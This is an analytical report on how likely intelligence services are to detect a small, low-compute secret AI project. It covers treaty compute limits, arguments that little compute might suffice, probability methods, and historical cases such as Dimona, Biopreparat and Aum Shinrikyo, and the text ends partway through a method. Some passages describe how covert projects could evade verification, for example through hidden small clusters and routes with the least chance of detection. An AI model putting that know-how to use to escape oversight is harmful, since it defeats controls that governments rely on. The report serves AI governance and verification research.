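# Estimating the Chance That Intelligence Services Detect a Small, Low-Compute AI Project

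## What a low-infrastructure AI project is, and the probability concepts needed

A low-infrastructure AI project tries to build general AI with little computing power and few people. General AI means software that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, up to running a company or a laboratory unaided. Analysts often measure computing power, or "compute", in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip that cost around $30,000 in 2025. A project with eight to a few hundred H100-equivalents and five to fifty staff counts as low-infrastructure, though both ranges are only conventions. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the five leading AI developers at between 0.6 million and 1.7 million H100-equivalents each at the end of 2025.

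### Why the question arises

Most detailed proposals for limiting advanced AI depend on finding chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce. The treaty limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s together outside a monitored site. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips using supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because frontier AI development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

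An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 40% of that is a reasonable assumption for sustained use. At that rate, 16 chips would pass the 10²² FLOP mark in 18 days but would need five years to reach 10²⁴. The 16-chip limit therefore works well against today's training methods, but it would do very little against a method that needed only 10²³ FLOP.

"Plan A", proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, depends on the same thing. Under it, the United States and China would locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) acknowledges that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, no deal between parties that distrust each other can work, since anyone might be hiding a few machines.

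Both plans therefore also try to slow research into better algorithms, and research is harder to watch than chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) catalogued 28 ways of checking compliance and concluded that the hardest problem is a data centre that inspectors do not know about. The possible violators he considers include a covert state programme and a handful of rogue academics, either of which could be a low-infrastructure project.

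### The case that little compute could be enough

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the most radical argument. He thinks large language models, the technology behind today's leading AI systems, are the wrong kind of algorithm for general AI and rely on enormous amounts of compute and engineering. He cites the human brain as evidence that a better kind exists. Its basic design has to fit in a small genome, yet that one design let people invent farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. If researchers discovered the brain's learning algorithm, Byrnes guesses that they could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one consumer gaming graphics card. He expects that getting from the first impressive prototype to an AI far beyond human ability would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work. Tens of thousands of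 actors would be able to build such systems, and knowing where the giant data centres are would help governments only marginally.

Byrnes had estimated the hardware requirements earlier, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. Counting one FLOP per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He then argues that programming the brain's learning method directly would take far less computation than imitating its neurons, perhaps by a factor of 100, though he admits he doesn't justify that number. He therefore treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative ceiling. A high-end gaming card in January 2023 could perform 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Byrnes gave 75% odds that one PC with such a card could run a human-level AI at human speed.

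Training a system takes more computation than running it. One estimate he cites puts the ratio in the hundreds of millions for language models. For a human it is about 20, since raising a newborn into a competent engineer takes about twenty times the brain activity of one year of the engineer's work. Twenty years of brain activity at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which eight H100s at 40% use could perform in seven and a half months.

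Byrnes's 75% is one person's considered judgement, unsupported by measurement. The approach depends on knowing how the cortex learns, and he acknowledges that nobody does, despite decades of work. His hardware figure also describes the situation about three years after the method becomes widely known, and he expects the same refinement to take longer if only a few people know the secret. A covert project would be in that position, so its first working system might need much more than one gaming card. By his own ranking, the most likely way for him to be badly wrong is that researchers miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. He has since raised his upper estimate of what an adult brain stores from 10 to 100 gigabytes, but has not changed his headline odds. He also estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models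 to lead smoothly to superhuman AI.

A more modest argument does rest on data. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. For each, he worked out from the original paper how much hardware the experiments had used. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, came out of experiments on a single machine with eight 2016-era chips and less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. According to Scher, Barnett found that researchers developed around half of the innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents.

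That finding is about inventing techniques, and it has limits. Many separate teams produced those innovations, and each could build on what the others had published. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failures that may have used far more compute. He also left out much of the later work of showing that an idea still holds in a large model. Requirements are rising too. The hardware behind a typical innovation roughly doubled each year, and on that trend the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. However, researchers with few chips would presumably learn to use them more efficiently. The data support the claim that a small group can do useful research on AI algorithms, but they don't show whether it could then build general AI with the results.

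### The case that scale matters

Training a leading model in 2026 takes far more compute than a small project could supply. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that the forum user backslashN drew from Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the user called this really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, and it may be for those that monitor only the very largest clusters. A small project would still fall far short, since eight H100s at 40% utilization would need about a thousand years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and 300 would need 26 years.

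Better algorithms could also close the gap, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites an estimate that this requirement falls by roughly a factor of three a year. Eight H100s perform about 10²³ FLOP in a year, a thousandth of 10²⁶, and at that rate a thousandfold gap would close in a little over six years. If the same rate applied to small projects, a single eight-chip server could match the Claude models of 2026 in the early 2030s.

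Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a strong reason to doubt that it applies. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same score. Combined, the improvements they tested saved less than a factor of ten. Other published improvements might contribute another factor of ten, which would leave the total below 100 at small scale.

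The rest of the 22,000 seems to come from innovations that save compute mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique might save a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the effect by training transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target score and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They estimate that the switch to transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. A small project would get only a little of the gain from these two changes.

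These experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the result but suggests that the field may have produced algorithms that favour large scale because everyone was scaling up. Researchers limited to a few chips might have looked for different kinds of algorithm and found them. The result also does not directly address Byrnes's argument, because he expects a new kind of algorithm with its own relation between compute and performance. The comparison of LSTMs with transformers confirms that such relations can differ, but it provides no evidence that an undiscovered algorithm would perform well with little compute.

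No low-infrastructure general AI is known to exist. With published methods, leading models use far more than a few hundred chips, and the argument that a few hundred could be enough depends on a discovery that nobody has announced. But the chance of detecting a project is a different quantity from the chance that it succeeds. If a government found Byrnes's argument convincing and secretly funded thirty people and a hundred chips, a foreign service could find or miss the project even if it failed.

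### How a service might find out

Detection means that a foreign service or inspectorate correctly concludes, by a stated date and with stated confidence, that a particular secret project exists. The evidence can come through several detection channels. Human sources are recruited agents, defectors or whistleblowers who tell someone about the project. Intercepted communications reveal what staff write and say to one another, or only who is in contact with whom. Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Trade and financial records can reveal chip purchases, rented computing time and unusual hiring. Publications, including papers, code and conference talks, sometimes reveal work that their authors did not mean to disclose. Where a treaty allows it, inspectors can also conduct interviews and searches.

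Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to be the best ways to detect covert projects. He also thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips, and chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

### Base rates, hazard rates and Bayes' rule

No one has a complete list of secret AI projects, so we can't calculate directly how often intelligence services find them. An estimate has to rely on other cases, and it mainly uses three probability concepts.

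A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which something happened. Suppose historians had a list of 20 secret programmes, and foreign services had detected 12 of them within five years. The base rate would be 60%. The 20 programmes are the reference class, the set of cases that someone has judged comparable, and a different choice of class can change the base rate. If only four of the 20 had fewer than fifty staff, and services had detected one of those four, the base rate for small programmes would be 25%. Those four resemble a low-infrastructure project more closely, but one more detection among them would have doubled the figure. Nearly every choice of reference class involves a trade-off between how similar the cases are to the project and how many cases there are.

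A base rate for detection within five years doesn't directly give the chance of detection within two years or ten. To estimate those, an analyst needs a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that a project not yet detected will be detected. If the hazard rate is 10% every year, the project has a 90% chance of staying hidden each year. Multiplying the five yearly chances gives 0.9⁵, or a 59% chance of staying hidden throughout, so the chance of detection is 41%. Adding 10% five times would give 50%, which is too high because a project found in the second year cannot be found again in the fourth.

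Detection can of course come on any day. Dividing each year into ever shorter steps, with the hazard spread evenly over them, turns the repeated multiplication into an exponential. With a constant hazard h per year, the chance of detection within T years is

P = 1 − exp(−h × T)

For h = 0.1 and T = 5 this is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. The small difference from 41% arises because a continuous rate of 0.1 amounts to a 9.5% chance over a full year. Some other values:

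| Hazard per year | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 10% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 20% | 18% | 63% | 86% |

The formula can also convert a base rate into a hazard. A base rate of 60% within five years implies a constant hazard of −ln(0.4) ÷ 5, or about 18% a year. If the detection channels work independently, their hazards add, so 4% a year from human sources and 2% from intercepted communications make 6%. Real hazards are seldom constant and probably rise when a project hires or buys equipment. An estimate can account for this by using a different h for each phase, multiplying each h by the length of its phase, and adding the results.

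Both tools take it for granted that there is a project to find. Bayes' rule deals with the reverse question, how likely a project is in view of the evidence, and whole numbers make it easiest to see. Imagine a service that watches 1,000 organisations, of which 10 run secret projects. Its screening flags 4 of those 10. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 innocent ones, which is about 50. So there are some 54 flagged organisations and only 4 real projects among them, and a flag means a probability of about 7%. In general terms, where "flag" can stand for any evidence:

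P(project | flag) = P(flag | project) × P(project) ÷ P(flag)

The bar means "given", and P(flag) is the probability of any flag, right or wrong. A flag here raised the probability sevenfold, from 1% to 7%, yet most flagged organisations are innocent because innocent organisations far outnumber the others.

The same rule applies when no evidence is found. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance that a certain country started a secret project five years ago, and no service has found anything since. If the hazard of detection is 10% a year, a real project would have stayed hidden with probability 61%. If there were no project, the services would certainly have found nothing, ignoring false alarms. The revised probability is therefore 0.20 × 0.61 ÷ (0.20 × 0.61 + 0.80), or 13%. With a hazard of only 2% a year, the same five years without a detection would lower the probability only to 18%.

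## Stating exactly what is to be estimated

An estimate of a secret project's chance of detection has to start by defining detection. It could mean that any evidence of the project ever reaches an intelligence service, or that a president hears of the project in time to respond. Two analysts who agree on every fact about the project can still put the chance at 60% and 9% if they use different definitions. A rate from past cases is only useful if it uses the same definition as the estimate.

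### From a piece of evidence to a decision

Getting from a hidden project to a government's response takes four stages. In collection, a service obtains some evidence, such as an intercepted message or an informant's tip. In recognition, an analyst sees that the evidence points to a secret AI project. Next comes confidence, when the service knows enough to conclude that the project exists. The last stage is timely belief, when leaders accept the conclusion while they can still do something about it. Any stage can fail even if everything before it went well, so the chances multiply. With invented figures:

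| Stage | Chance if the previous stage succeeded | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 60% | 60% |
| Recognition | 50% | 30% |
| Confidence | 60% | 18% |
| Timely belief | 50% | 9% |

The probability of detection in the strict sense, meaning a correct and confident conclusion, is 18% here. A historian who counts a trace of the project in the archives as a success is measuring something closer to the 60%. For a minister who wants a usable warning, the relevant figure is the 9%.

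The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a study from the US National Academies, gives examples of failures at different steps in the chain. In 1974 US intelligence knew that India could test a nuclear device at any time, but it failed to collect or recognize evidence of the preparations at the test site, and the explosion came as a surprise. With China, the failure came later in the chain. An American estimate of April 1962 described a plant at Lanzhou as a suspected uranium enrichment facility that was unfinished and unlikely to make weapons-grade uranium before 1965. China tested a bomb made with uranium from that plant in 1964.

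Timely belief also faces obstacles. The National Research Council considered a case in which the United States wanted inspectors to visit a suspicious site. The United States might hesitate to reveal evidence that could expose its sources, and other governments might hesitate to approve the visit. Under the treaty banning nuclear tests, at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive body must approve it. The council thought that commercial satellite images and private sharing of secrets would usually overcome both problems.

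*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists steps that a verifier could take after an ambiguous finding. It could ask for clarification, investigate further, demand more intrusive checks, or demand a pause in a computing cluster's work. If the verifier found a violation, it would still have to establish whether a company had acted alone or with its government's backing. A short project may leave little time for all this.

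### A project that exists and a project that might

A detection probability normally assumes that the project exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, similarly defined detection probability in its 2001 *Safeguards Glossary* as the chance that its activities lead to detection if someone has diverted a given amount of nuclear material. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, also describe this condition as the usual one.

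Policymakers often want the reverse probability, which is the chance that a project exists given that nobody has found one. It depends heavily on how likely they thought a project was beforehand. If a service with a 40% chance of finding any real project finds nothing, an initial probability of 1% falls to 0.6%, while one of 50% falls only to 37.5%. *Detecting Undeclared Reprocessing and Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Glaser, Walker and Patton, 2016) makes a related point about nuclear inspections, where concluding that a country has no secret sites means proving a negative.

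Keeping the two apart also makes it clearer which one a piece of evidence bears on. Scher guesses that outlawing frontier AI research would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If he is right, there would be fewer secret projects to find, but the remaining ones would not necessarily be easier to find, and their staff might well be more careful.

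Finding every secret project is also much harder than finding a particular one. Scher calls a cluster of 8 H100-equivalents "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world, though he leaves a full analysis outside the scope of his paper. If ten secret projects each had an independent 60% chance of detection, a service would almost certainly find at least one, but it would have only a 0.6% chance of finding all ten. Finding a cluster is also different from finding a project, because most small clusters presumably belong to lawful users, and a whistleblower could expose a project whose chips nobody had located.

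### What the analyst has to fix

The estimate should specify who is looking. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that a Soviet satellite had found an apparent nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Anyone scoring that case has to decide whether it counts as a Soviet success, an American one, or simply detection by somebody. The searcher's legal powers also matter, because detection is harder for a foreign service with no right of entry. When the National Research Council judged that a secret nuclear weapons programme would very likely not escape early detection, it assumed an agreement under which countries declare all their nuclear facilities and inspectors can visit suspicious sites.

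**The deadline.** Detection is most useful if it comes early enough for governments to respond before the project succeeds. If a project needs five years and the hazard rate is 10% a year, the chance of detection before it finishes is 39%. If leaders need a year to act, the service has only four years to detect it, and the chance drops to 33%. Because the finishing date is uncertain, an analyst can average the chance of detection over several possible dates. If the project is equally likely to take two years or ten, the chances of detection before it finishes are 18% and 63%, which average to 41%. Using the average duration of six years instead would give 45%, which is a little too high because each extra year adds less to the chance of detection than the one before.

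**The confidence required.** Baker and colleagues mention 90% as a level of certainty that a verifier might accept. A lower threshold brings earlier detections and more false alarms. For North Korea, the choice between counting suspicion and counting confirmation moves the date of detection by about a decade. The country came under suspicion in the early 1980s, when it started building a small reactor that could produce plutonium, but inspectors confirmed only in 1992 and 1993 that it had separated plutonium from used fuel. The estimate also depends on what the service has to conclude, since suspecting a weapons programme and proving that plutonium exists are different findings.

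**The type of project.** Scher's analysis covers three kinds of actor:

- Covert state teams are very good at security and may have secret data centres. Foreign services may not know that they exist. Scher's example is a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and its own government would presumably obstruct any search.
- Established firms, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, are skilled, generally law-abiding and already familiar to the authorities. Inspectors know where to look and need to learn whether anyone inside is doing forbidden work. They could place auditors in the building or use AI to screen the firm's code.
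- Rogue academics and poorly funded researchers may have ideological motives. Scher expects them to make progress slowly, with contributions from many people, or through a new kind of AI, if at all. Some might publish their findings or organise events, which would make them easier to spot.

A small secret team could exist in any of these settings, but we can't assume that a detection rate for one applies to another. The rate that inspectors achieved at a cooperative firm would be a poor estimate of the chance of detecting a state team whose existence nobody suspects.

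Organisers can also adapt to whoever is looking for them. Baker and colleagues note that a violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a system of checks is about as good as its weakest part. An average over all past programmes may therefore overstate the chance of detecting a well-advised one. Baker and colleagues' fairly hopeful conclusions concern thousands of AI chips running for months. They warn that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work are unlikely to be reliable against small deployments, which need few people.

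### Two nuclear precedents

Nuclear inspectors faced a similarly vague question. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the standard agreement between the IAEA and member states left its key terms undefined. An advisory group identified four terms that needed numerical values: the quantity of material, the time allowed, the risk of detection and the chance of a false alarm.

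The quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear device. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The time limit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. For plutonium in used reactor fuel, the estimate is one to three months, so the 2001 glossary gives a detection goal of three months. For low-enriched uranium, the estimate is three to twelve months and the goal is one year. For plutonium that is ready for use, the goal is one month, but converting plutonium metal into bomb parts would take only seven to ten days, so inspectors could meet the goal and still be too late.

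A detection probability of 90% is the strictest of the IAEA's standard settings. In 2001 the agency listed 90% as "high" and 20% as "low". The 2022 edition of its glossary has three levels, 20%, 50% and 90%. Inspectors use these figures to decide how many items to check, and the IAEA notes that the probability they achieve can be lower.

In an invented example, a store has 100 containers that should each hold one kilogram of plutonium, but the state has secretly emptied eight of them. Inspectors who check 25 containers at random have a 91% chance of picking at least one of the eight. If their instrument recognises an emptied container only 80% of the time, the chance of detection falls to 84%. The IAEA calls the chance of picking an emptied container the selection probability and the chance of recognising it the identification probability. These correspond closely to collection and recognition.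 The agency also limits the probability of a false alarm, which it usually set at 5% or less in 2001. In 2022 it gave 1% as an example.

This precision applies to material that a state has declared. Pilat, Budlong-Sylvester and Stanbor, in *Expert Elicitation and the Problem of Detecting Undeclared Activities*, explain that detection probabilities are well characterised for declared material, but that it is uncertain how well searches for undeclared activities work. A secret AI project is much more like an undeclared activity. An agency can also meet a precise target without stopping illicit work. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, observes that in the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, the IAEA seemed to have formally met its time limits while the countries continued the work.

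AI also has no equivalent of the 8-kilogram figure for plutonium. Physicists and engineers know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how many chips general AI needs. A treaty could set a limit, such as 16 H100s, and inspectors could then measure how well they find clusters above it, but they still would not know whether a smaller cluster was harmless.

The National Research Council reversed the question and asked how large an undeclared stockpile or production effort could be before others would probably notice. In one example, a state has 100 tons of nuclear material, and inspectors can estimate the total to within 2 tons with 95% confidence. They raise the alarm if the state declares less than the bottom of their range. A state that hid 0.4 tons would escape this check 94% of the time. Hiding 2 tons would work only about half the time, so a state can't safely hide an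 amount equal to the margin of error.

The study applies this reasoning to real stockpiles and estimates that Russia and the United States could each hide material for several hundred weapons from such accounting. Britain, France and China could hide enough for one or two dozen, and India, Pakistan and Israel enough for one or two weapons at most. These figures leave out informants and other intelligence, which would improve the chances of detection.

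The answer was very different for producing new material. Even an experienced state would need at least several hundred people for a completely secret weapons programme, and one leak could expose it. Existing weapons need hardly any staff, and hundreds of weapons could fit in a building the size of a house. In staffing and physical size, a low-infrastructure AI project looks more like the hidden stockpile, although unlike a stockpile it requires continuing work.

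An analyst can reverse the AI question in the same way and ask how long a project could run before its chance of detection reached 20%. With a hazard rate of 5% a year, the answer is −ln(0.8) ÷ 0.05, or about four and a half years. This form helps treaty designers, who need to know what a treaty would miss. For judging one suspected project, it's more natural to take the project as given and estimate the probability of detecting it.

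### A template

The following question leaves a blank for each choice:

> Suppose that [type of actor] in [country and legal setting] starts a secret AI project on [date] with [number] staff and [number] H100-equivalents, and that the project would succeed on [date] without interference. What is the probability that [service or inspectorate], with [powers and sources], correctly concludes by [deadline], with at least [confidence], that this particular project exists?

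For a covert state project, the completed version could read:

> Suppose a government secretly starts an AI project on its own territory on 1 January 2027 with 30 staff and 100 H100-equivalents, and the project would succeed on 1 January 2032 if nobody interfered. No treaty gives foreigners a right to inspect. What is the probability that by 1 January 2031 US intelligence agencies, using their own sources and whatever allies share, correctly conclude with at least 90% confidence that this particular project exists? They must identify the sponsor and at least one site or senior staff member. A general suspicion that the country is doing secret AI research does not count.

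## Building a base rate from past secret programmes

An analyst can start to answer the template's question by looking at past programmes that organisers also tried to hide. The best documented are secret nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. The table below lists eleven. Iran appears twice because foreign services found its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow separately.

The start is the year of the decision or, for a single plant, the year construction began. Suspicion is the first year a foreign government correctly suspected that particular programme, and confirmation is the year outsiders had enough evidence to be confident it existed. The lags run from the start to each of these dates. All dates are rounded to whole years, and a historian could reasonably move several of them by two or three years. The staff figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

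| Programme | Start | Suspicion | Confirmation | Lags (years) | What broke the secret | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | 1943 | 1946 | 1949 | 3 and 6 | Radioactive debris from the first test | Hundreds of thousands |
| Israel's Dimona reactor | 1955 | 1958 | 1960 | 3 and 5 | Aerial photographs, a visiting scientist | Thousands |
| South Africa's bombs | 1974 | 1977 | 1993 | 3 and 19 | The government's own announcement | Hundreds |
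| Soviet Biopreparat (biological weapons) | 1974 | 1980 | 1989 | 6 and 15 | A defector | Over 30,000 |
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 1991 | 9 and 9 | A defector, post-war inspectors | Thousands |
| Aum Shinrikyo (chemical and biological weapons) | 1990 | None | 1995 | None and 5 | The group's own attack | Dozens |
| Libya's centrifuges | 1995 | 2000 | 2003 | 5 and 8 | Agents among the suppliers, a seized cargo | Unknown, small |
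| North Korean enrichment | 1996 | 1999 | 2010 | 3 and 14 | The government's own display | Unknown |
| Iran's Natanz plant | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 1 and 2 | Satellite images, an exile group | Unknown |
| Syria's Al Kibar reactor | 2001 | 2005 | 2007 | 4 and 6 | Photographs from inside | Unknown |
| Iran's Fordow plant | 2006 | 2007 | 2009 | 1 and 3 | Human sources, satellite images | Unknown |

An intelligence service can know that a programme exists and still misjudge its progress. American intelligence was following the Soviet bomb effort by 1946, but on 1 July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb before mid-1951. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. *Book Review Roundtable*, by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, discusses a historian's claim that poor organisation caused the failure, and finds lack of access a better explanation. The United States had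 become sure that Nazi Germany was not building a bomb only after American troops reached German laboratories and scientists. It had no such opportunity in the Soviet Union.

Detection also depended on access in Iraq. Foreign services had long suspected that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb, but did not suspect that his engineers were enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. International inspectors were visiting Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the inspection system of the time concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. The enrichment work was uncovered only after Iraq lost the 1991 war, when a defector described the machines and inspectors with new powers caught Iraqi trucks driving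 them away.

Hansen (2011), who helped to write American national intelligence estimates, describes the Libyan and Syrian cases in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*. In 2000 the CIA reportedly recruited a Swiss businessman to track the black-market network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology. Information from the businessman and his associates helped governments to seize centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Syria hid its reactor inside an ordinary-looking building without a cooling tower, and the United States relied heavily on Israeli intelligence to identify it. Hansen thinks American intelligence has judged secret nuclear programmes correctly more often than not.

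In South Africa and North Korea, the government itself ended the secrecy. South Africa began dismantling its six bombs in July 1990 and announced them only in March 1993, according to *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a chapter of a National Research Council study. North Korea showed a finished centrifuge hall to visiting American scientists in November 2010. In 2002, Washington had accused it of enriching uranium, but American officials later became less sure how far the work had gone.

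### Dimona: photographs that nobody followed up

Israel committed to a nuclear option in about 1955, reached a secret agreement with France two years later, and soon began digging near Dimona. American U-2 spy planes photographed major construction there from early 1958, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Israel claimed the site was a textile factory. The CIA also learned that Norway had sold Israel heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Hansen writes that by the late 1950s American intelligence was convinced that Israel had a secret weapons programme.

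The historians Avner Cohen and William Burr give American intelligence much less credit. In a passage quoted in the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, they date the American discovery to the last months of 1960, more than five years after Israel's decision and at least two years after the digging began. An official post-mortem in January 1961 found that American agencies had held enough information to recognise the project sooner. The two accounts are consistent if they describe different stages of detection, with the agencies having collected the evidence by 1958 but not recognising what it showed until 1960. Cohen and Burr argue that even one more year of warning might have ended the project, because Washington could have pressed France and Norway to withdraw.

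Finding the reactor did not establish its purpose. When American scientists visited Dimona in May 1961, its director told them that the reactor would prepare Israel for nuclear power, as Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* describes. President Kennedy wanted two inspections a year, but Israel allowed fewer and kept them shorter than he wanted. In 1974 the United States estimated that Israel had 10 to 20 nuclear weapons, and in the 1980s it estimated 20 to 30. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, gave a newspaper an account and photographs that implied Israel had 100 to 200.

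Other services did worse. In 1974 West German intelligence could only tell the chancellor that Israel would have had enough plutonium for four or five bombs, and in 1985 it still had no proof of a weapon. East German spies got much of what they knew from contacts in the West German government. The five-year lag in the table is therefore for the best-equipped service in the world, watching a friendly country.

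### Biopreparat: thirty thousand people and one defector

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons gave nobody a right to inspect sites. The Soviet Union signed it and then enlarged its programme. In 1974 it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy director before defecting in 1992, said it employed more than 30,000 people at about forty sites.

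Western governments did see signs. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 60 people in Sverdlovsk, and in 1980 the United States publicly asked whether it had leaked from a weapons laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this believable. The laboratory belonged to the army, not Biopreparat. American analysts also had satellite images of suspicious plants, including several of Biopreparat's, but a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

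The defection of Vladimir Pasechnik in October 1989 settled the matter. Pasechnik, who directed one of the network's institutes in Leningrad, approached the British during a trip to Paris. His account convinced the British and American governments that the programme was far larger than they had supposed. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, where their hosts still denied everything. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

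Biopreparat stayed secret for fifteen years despite the number of people involved. Most of them knew only their own part of the work, Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad, and the cover story was partly true. A small AI project in a closed state could have all three advantages. It would also have far fewer potential defectors than Biopreparat, where only a few people ever defected.

### Aum Shinrikyo: small, careless and overlooked

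The closest case in size to a low-infrastructure AI project is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that killed 13 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The group was wealthy and had about 10,000 members in Japan, but only a few dozen people worked on weapons. They started with biological agents in 1990, failed, and turned to sarin in 1993.

The group hid its activities poorly. In the summer of 1993 it released anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo headquarters, and neighbours complained of the smell. Health officials took samples, but nobody identified the bacterium in them until years later. The strain was a harmless one used in animal vaccines. In September 1993 Australian customs officers stopped members carrying chemicals, some in bottles labelled as hand soap, and a court fined two of the members. The members then went to a remote sheep station the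 group had bought, where they tested sarin on sheep. Australian police worked this out only after the Tokyo attack.

In June 1994 Aum released sarin in Matsumoto and killed seven people, but the police at first suspected a local resident. Late that year the police found a by-product of sarin in soil near Aum's compound. They planned a raid for March 1995, and Aum attacked the Tokyo subway to disrupt the raid. A US Senate inquiry later found that American agencies had given Aum almost no attention, although it had recruited thousands of followers in Russia and tried to buy equipment in several countries.

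Foreign services had nearly five years and several pieces of physical evidence and still detected nothing. Japan's police did better, but only after people had died. Aum had no government to protect it, which should have made it easier to find than a state project, but it also gave foreign services little reason to look. A state that spies already watch would get more attention, as would a small AI company with a famous founder.

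### What the Nuclear Latency dataset can add

Eleven famous cases are a narrow basis for a rate. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) compiled a systematic list of nuclear facilities in *Almost nuclear*. Their Nuclear Latency dataset covers plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, the two ways of obtaining the material for a bomb. They searched open sources on all 69 countries that had ever operated a research reactor, and included a plant only if they found at least two independent sources for it. The original version had 241 plants built between 1939 and 2012, and Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016) has 253.

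Fuhrmann and Tkach classify a plant as covert if its construction began without the knowledge of the international community. Of the 31 countries with any such plant, 21 (68%) had built at least one in secret. The share of plants built in secret could be quite different, since each country counts only once, however many plants it hid. Fuhrmann and Tkach add that all 21 countries arguably had dedicated weapons programmes, so secrecy was normal among states that wanted a bomb.

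The dataset includes only plants that outsiders eventually learned about, so the 68% is not a detection rate. The documentation for the 253-plant version, *nl_1.2_df*, lists 20 variables, including the start and end years of construction and operation, but none gives the year anyone discovered a plant. An analyst who added that year for each covert plant would have a much better basis for a hazard rate than the eleven cases here. The work would be slow but feasible, because the dataset already supplies the start dates. It would also bring in laboratory-scale plants, which make up 40% of the original list and rarely become famous.

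### From the table to a hazard rate

If the hazard of detection is constant, the best estimate of it is the number of detections divided by the total number of years that programmes spent undetected. A programme that ended or revealed itself before a foreign service confirmed it adds its years to the total, because it could have been detected in any of them, but it doesn't add a detection.

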